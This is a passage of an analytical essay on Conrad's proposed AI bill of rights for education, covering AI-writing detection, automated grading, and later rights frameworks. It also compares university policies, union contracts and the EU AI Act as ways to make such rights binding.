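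Excluding scores altogether, though, would leave instructors to rely on their hunches. Isley and colleagues asked admissions officers to judge whether essays were by humans or AI. Given one essay of each kind, the officers would rate the AI essay as more suspicious about 70% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and a good detector would do far better than the officers. Anecdotal evidence suggests that people, like detectors, also mistake autistic students' writing for AI. A student's simple denial is weak evidence too, since 56% of applicants in the 2025 cycle submitted at least one essay that was probably AI-written, after signing a statement that they had not used generative AI.

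A workable rule would let instructors use a score from a detector with a known, low error rate to open a conversation with a student, but never to decide a cheating charge. Karr and colleagues call detector output "weak evidence". That is about right on whether the student cheated, but it seems too dismissive on whether a model contributed to the wording. A high score from Pangram on a full-length essay is now fairly good evidence that one did.

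The appeal also can't help a student whose instructor suspects AI use and gives a term paper a B-minus without making a charge, because the student has nothing to appeal. The admissions officers likewise gave lower ratings to essays they suspected were AI-written, even after the researchers adjusted for the essays' quality and for whether AI had written them.

### Notice and legal rights

The fifth right covers automated grading. Students should know when an instructor or institution uses "an automated process" to assess their assignments, and may assume that a qualified human makes the final evaluative decisions. They may always choose human assessment, and may appeal an automated assessment.

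Suppose an introductory biology course has 600 students and ten multiple-choice quizzes, all marked by machine. One sentence in the syllabus would meet the requirement for notice. The instructor arguably makes the final decision when she signs off on the course grades. But the right to choose a human has no exceptions, so every student could ask a teaching assistant to mark every quiz by hand. Marking 6,000 quizzes at a minute each would take 100 hours and produce the same marks. If the answer key is wrong, an appeal would correct the marks for all 600 students at once.

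Conrad's phrase "evaluative decisions" suggests work that takes judgment, and a sensible university would apply the right only to such work. She was surely not thinking of answer keys. If the same course had a language model mark short written answers, a student would have a real reason to want a person to read hers. Such answers are also expensive for people to grade, and an instructor with 600 students is most tempted to automate grading them.

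The evidence on how AI grading compares with human grading is less clear than the evidence on AI detection. Isley and colleagues had a language model score admissions essays on seven qualities, such as grammar, clarity and voice. Its scores had a 70% correlation with the ratings of five admissions officers, which means they account for about half the variation in the officers' ratings. The researchers had chosen the weights for the seven qualities to match those ratings as closely as possible, so an off-the-shelf grader might do worse. They were also ranking applicants, which is a different task from judging whether a student has understood the course material.

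A correlation of 70% is good enough to sort essays roughly, but a student on the border between two grades should not have to depend on it. But two human graders would disagree as well, and humans are sometimes harsher than the model. The officers marked down essays they thought were "very likely" AI-generated more severely than the model did. A student whose prose happens to sound like a chatbot's might do better with the model, and Conrad's wording lets her stay with machine grading, subject to a human's final decision.

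The sixth right, protection of legal rights, repeats the last educator right word for word, including its circular parenthesis.

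## Who has used the proposal, and has any of it become binding?

No university, school district or legislature appears to have made the Education Blueprint binding. Its most substantial use so far has been by a group of researchers and schoolteachers, who drew on it for their own list of rights, published in May 2024. It also appears on reading lists, and at least one scholar has used it in an argument. Several later documents resemble it, including one that a national advocacy group announced as the first of its kind. The resemblance is weak evidence of influence, because people who think about AI in classrooms tend to call for disclosure, privacy and a human to appeal to, whether or not they have read Conrad.

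### Reading lists and a citation

The University of Kansas, Conrad's employer, recommends the essay. Its *Guidance for Students* lists the essay as further reading, next to a *New York Times* glossary and a David Brooks column, and its *Guidance for Instructors* includes it among work by colleagues. The Critical AI Literacy Institute at the City University of New York includes the 2024 journal version in a selected bibliography of about three dozen articles on its *Research* page. These listings suggest that some people who teach about AI think the essay is worth reading, but they don't show whether any of them runs a course differently because of it.

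MacArthur makes more use of it, quoting the opt-out right to support her argument that universities should treat writing by students and faculty as intellectual property. She concludes that it is unfair and unethical for schools to pay high prices for commercial chatbots. That conclusion goes well beyond the right itself. A student who opts out protects her own work while her classmates keep using the chatbot, so a university could honor every opt-out and still think the chatbot worth buying.

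MacArthur also gives examples and prices of tools that educators have built, which Conrad's essay does not. PapyrusAI, from the University of California, Irvine, costs about a dollar per user per month. MyEssayFeedback, which 23 colleges and universities were using as of 2024, will cost $2 to $3 per student per course in a California project that MacArthur helps lead. Both tools meet Conrad's demand that teachers help with design. But they run on OpenAI's models, though under stricter privacy terms, so they don't meet her demand for ethically obtained training data.

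The citation comes from someone with an indirect connection to Conrad. Conrad thanks the writing instructor Anna Mills for comments on her earliest draft, and Mills later advised on MyEssayFeedback and co-edited the book that contains MacArthur's chapter. This suggests that the list has circulated mainly among people who already shared its concerns, though it doesn't weaken MacArthur's argument. Published criticism of the list is hard to find.

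### The EngageAI list and the card games

The document that clearly draws on Conrad's essay is *An AI Bill of Rights for Educators* (Amendola, Bass and colleagues, 2024), which an EngageAI Institute task force of 14 researchers and practitioners wrote for schools rather than universities. They say they "drew inspiration" from both the White House Blueprint and Conrad's. They had already cited her in a version dated 28 March 2024, eight months after her essay went online.

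The task force's six rights are support, agency, fairness, equitable access, advocacy and information. Agency, which lets teachers choose whether, when and how to use AI, is almost the same as Conrad's autonomy. Support overlaps with her right to professional development, but Conrad wanted training that covered the harms of these systems, while the task force wants support "for using AI tools", including hardware and software as well as training. Fairness, which covers harmful bias, has no counterpart among Conrad's educator rights and is closer to the White House principle on discrimination.

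The task force's right to information improves on Conrad's proposal, which would let experts question a vendor but doesn't say what the vendor should have to tell them. The task force's list covers who made the tool and for what purpose, how it handles data, its environmental impact, and the research on whether it is safe and works in classrooms. A school could turn that list into a form and refuse to consider any product that came without a completed one.

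The newer list is weaker than Conrad's on purchasing. Her first right gives educators input before the institution buys anything. The nearest equivalent in the newer list is "advocacy, for and by educators", which includes selecting, adopting or resisting tools, but teachers can already advocate and administrators can already ignore them.

The task force's largest addition is equitable access, which is in tension with Conrad's list. The task force wants teachers and students to have high-quality tools, with smaller gaps between free and paid versions. A district could meet this goal by buying the paid version for everyone, much as California State University did, and two professors defended that contract on grounds of equitable access. Conrad's list includes no right to a chatbot, and most of her rights help people question or refuse one. A teacher whose students can afford only the free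 version of a useful tool would get more help from the task force than from Conrad. The task force acknowledges the tension between giving students access and protecting them from harm.

The task force also defines a right as a "justified claim on others", justified by common standards of practice or morality. It takes the phrase from an essay by Manuel Velasquez and colleagues for the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics. The task force says such claims would ideally match legal protections, but don't always. This is much clearer than Conrad's parenthesis about legal rights, which is circular. A teacher can have a good moral claim to training even if no court would order her district to provide it. But a claim on others requires someone with a duty to meet it, and the six rights don't say who that is.

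Kip Glazer, principal of Mountain View High School and a member of the task force, describes in *Learners Light the Way* how she and students in the school's technology internship program turned the document into a card game. The students wrote 18 scenarios for the six rights. Three students presented the game with her at an education technology conference in 2025, where a visitor from Missouri wanted it for training teachers in her district. The students then decided they should have their own list, with a second card game. The list's six headings spell RIGHTS: reasonable, informed, guided, honesty, tools and support.

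Conrad's influence here is indirect at best. Glazer credits the EngageAI document and doesn't mention her. The students seem to have worked from rights for teachers, although Conrad had published a list for students two years earlier. "Guided" sounds like her right to guidance, but guidance is also an obvious thing for a teenager to want when a school's rules are confusing.

The EngageAI Institute published another set of rights in *Educational Rights in a Future of AI* (2026), a post about the duties of companies that make educational AI. The first is "the right to say no", which is close to a right Conrad later considered adding to her own list. But the institute argues from research ethics that selling a classroom tool without enough evidence of its effect on learning amounts to experimenting on students and teachers.

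### Student Defense's bill of rights

Student Defense (2026), a legal advocacy group for students, released its "Student AI Bill of Rights" on 3 April 2026. The table compares its five articles with Conrad's student rights.

| Article | Nearest right in the Education Blueprint | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| I. Transparency and notice | Notice; partly guidance | Covers any AI that evaluates students, tracks them or decides their educational future. Conrad's notice covers only the grading of assignments. |
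| II. Human oversight and appeal | Notice; appeal | Covers high-stakes decisions on admission, academic standing and finances. Conrad lets students choose a human grader even for minor work. |
| III. Data sovereignty and intellectual property | Privacy and creative control | Students keep ownership of their work and personal data. Conrad lets them opt out of a risky assignment. |
| IV. Safe use of AI | None | Promises an education free from bias by automated systems. Conrad leaves bias to the White House principles. |
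| V. A share in AI and its benefits | None | Requires colleges to prepare students to work with AI. Conrad guarantees training only to educators. |

Student Defense wrote for a student dealing with a whole institution, from recruitment to financial aid to counseling, while Conrad wrote for a student in a particular class. According to eCampus News' *Students need more than AI access–they need AI rights*, Student Defense's text says students should know whether they are talking to a human or an AI agent, and whether a college or an outside company can keep their data. It also asks colleges to prevent a two-tier system in which richer students pay for better tools. Student Defense's summary of the five articles has no equivalent of a student's right, in Conrad's proposal, to ask about AI without arousing suspicion, or of her rule that a charge of misusing AI must meet the same standard of evidence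 as any other charge.

The approaches would lead to different results for student work. A student who owns her essay has grounds to object if the university lets a vendor profit from it, even if she was happy to do the assignment. Conrad's opt-out would help her only if she saw the risk in advance and was willing to ask for something else.

The press release's claim that the framework is "the first of its kind for the higher education sector" is wrong if taken broadly. Conrad's list, which appeared almost three years earlier, included rights for college students, and eCampus News reported on it for a higher-education audience in September 2023. *A student declaration of rights* (2024) announced another pledge and declaration on students and AI in November 2024. A narrower claim might be true, because Student Defense wrote only for American postsecondary students and covered admissions and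 financial aid as well as teaching.

The new list isn't necessarily a copy of Conrad's. Student Defense doesn't mention Conrad in the release and says the text came out of six months of conversations with dozens of stakeholders, including faculty, students and administrators. Two groups worried about the same software could easily settle on notice and appeal independently.

Student Defense has more people behind its list than Conrad had, but no obvious adopters either. Its *AI is Rapidly Transforming Higher Education* names dozens of advisers from universities and education groups, and says that working group members take part as individuals, not on behalf of their employers. It names no college that has signed on. Digital Watch's *Student AI rights framework unveiled* accurately calls the text a "proposed framework". In September, Student Defense published a second report, on the risks of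 AI in higher education. Sanchez (2026) summarizes the report's message in her headline, *Student Protections Haven't Kept Up With Higher Ed's Adoption of AI*. Student Defense seems to be conceding that few colleges had adopted its list in the five months since they were invited to.

The University of Maine at Presque Isle recommends the Student Defense text on its *Student AI Bill of Rights* page and asks readers what a faculty version would look like. Conrad had already answered that question in 2023, as had the EngageAI task force in 2024.

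### What universities have written into their rules

The University of Kansas lists Conrad's essay on its student page but has not turned it into policy. According to the same page, the university has no institution-wide policy specific to generative AI in teaching and learning, so the ordinary rules on academic misconduct apply. Instructors "should" explain their own rules, and students are responsible for understanding them. The university also warns students not to enter personal information into AI tools. That is sensible advice, but it leaves students to manage the risk, whereas Conrad says the institution has an obligation to protect them.

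Yeshiva University's *Undergraduate Artificial Intelligence in Teaching and Learning Policy* (2026) is a much closer match, though the university has no visible connection to Conrad. The policy gives every assignment a level from 0, where AI is not allowed, to 4, where it is required. If the instructor states no level, the level is 0. This supplies the default that Conrad's right to guidance lacks, but it is strict. Under it, a student who brainstorms with a chatbot has broken the rules unless somebody gave her written permission.

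At Yeshiva, a good-faith question can never count against a student, and a student who follows the instructor's written answer is "fully protected". If no answer arrives before the deadline, she must follow the strictest plausible reading of the rules and note that she asked. Conrad's right to consultation does not cover unanswered questions. Yeshiva also allows an AI detector's output to be used to start a conversation with a student, but not as the sole basis for a finding of misconduct.

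The instructor must review and confirm every grade, which satisfies Conrad's demand that a human make the final decision, but students cannot insist that a person do the marking from the start. Faculty may not put student work into consumer AI tools. If an assignment requires AI, the university must provide at least one free tool. But the main text gives students no general right to opt out, so a student who objects to the approved chatbot would have to persuade her instructor.

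These protections would matter at a misconduct hearing. If a panel found a student guilty on a detector score alone, she could cite the sentence that forbids it. The duties on instructors are harder to enforce. Instructors "should" answer questions promptly and are "expected" to disclose substantial use of AI in course materials, but the policy sets no penalty if they don't. It's also unclear when the policy takes effect, because the August 2026 document still has the placeholder "[DATE]" where the date should be.

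An individual instructor can make such rights binding more quickly. In *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework*, Pisan (2026) describes a 46-student course at the University of Washington Bothell in which he agreed to be bound by a "Student Bill of AI Rights" with three provisions: full disclosure of where he used AI, an appeal to a human against any AI grade without penalty, and a requirement that he personally solve any AI-generated problem before assigning it. The first two are close to Conrad's, but Pisan does not cite her. Google's chatbot Gemini had written the class exercise and offered all three provisions as sample rights, which the students discussed in groups and endorsed.

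The appeal turned out to be unnecessary because students received full credit just for submitting the in-class exercises, whatever score out of five Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, gave them. Some students resented the arrangement anyway. One wrote that "it felt like I was being taught by Claude". Another said that because Pisan disclosed the prompts behind his assignments, it was harder not to use AI in the same way. They objected that he had handed over part of his job, which a right to appeal a grade doesn't address. Conrad's list would not have helped much either, since her right to notice doesn't cover slides or assignments that a chatbot wrote.

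Pisan followed the rules voluntarily. Nobody could have forced him to, and his promise does not bind whoever teaches the course next.

### Laws and contracts

American law offers students little help in enforcing rights like Conrad's. FERPA, the student-records law she invoked, is weak even where it applies. Clarke (2026) writes that the Department of Education has never fined an institution for violating it and relies instead on voluntary compliance. Students whose universities mishandle their records can complain to the department, but the Supreme Court held in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* that they cannot sue over FERPA violations under the main federal civil rights statute.

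AASA's *The Students First Act* (2026) passed by 84 votes to 14 in a mock senate at the Edward M. Kennedy Institute in Boston, so it binds nobody. It contains a right to know about all data collection and to refuse whatever is unnecessary. According to Education Week (2026), the students arrived with their own proposals, which the institute's staff combined into a first draft. The act's overlap with Conrad's essay therefore more likely comes from those proposals than from the essay.

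Contracts look more promising for teachers. Fortune (2026) reported that Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, pointed to the limits of existing law to explain her union's contract-based approach to AI in schools. The faculty union at California State University is attempting a similar approach in its bargaining. Unlike a list of principles, a contract gives teachers a grievance procedure, though it protects only the people it covers.

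Occasionally an older law produces the result Conrad wanted. In November 2026 the University of Kentucky excused an administrator from using AI, as a religious accommodation for his humanism. Golden (2026) reports in *U of Kentucky grants employee religious exemption from AI use* that the university found he could still perform the essential functions of his job. Few American professors have a written right like his to refuse AI at work. A colleague who objected only to AI's energy use or its effect on teaching would probably have no such claim, because the accommodation depends on religious belief.

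The European Union's AI Act, which Conrad cited when it was still a draft, goes furthest toward making some of her student rights law. The version adopted in 2024 classifies several uses of AI in education as high-risk, including deciding admissions, evaluating learning outcomes and monitoring for cheating during tests. An institution that uses such a system must assign competent people to oversee it and tell students when it helps make decisions about them. Students can also ask for an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them. Conrad's list does not include this right, but she wanted the White House principle of notice and explanation made law. The Act does not give students the right to choose a human grader or opt out of an assignment.

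The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start of the high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as education, so the original date is unreliable for planning. Since 2 February 2025, the Act has separately banned schools and universities from using AI to infer students' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act is less clear about the software that worried Conrad most. Its wording on cheating covers monitoring students "during tests", which fits a camera in an exam room much better than a detector that an instructor runs on a take-home essay.
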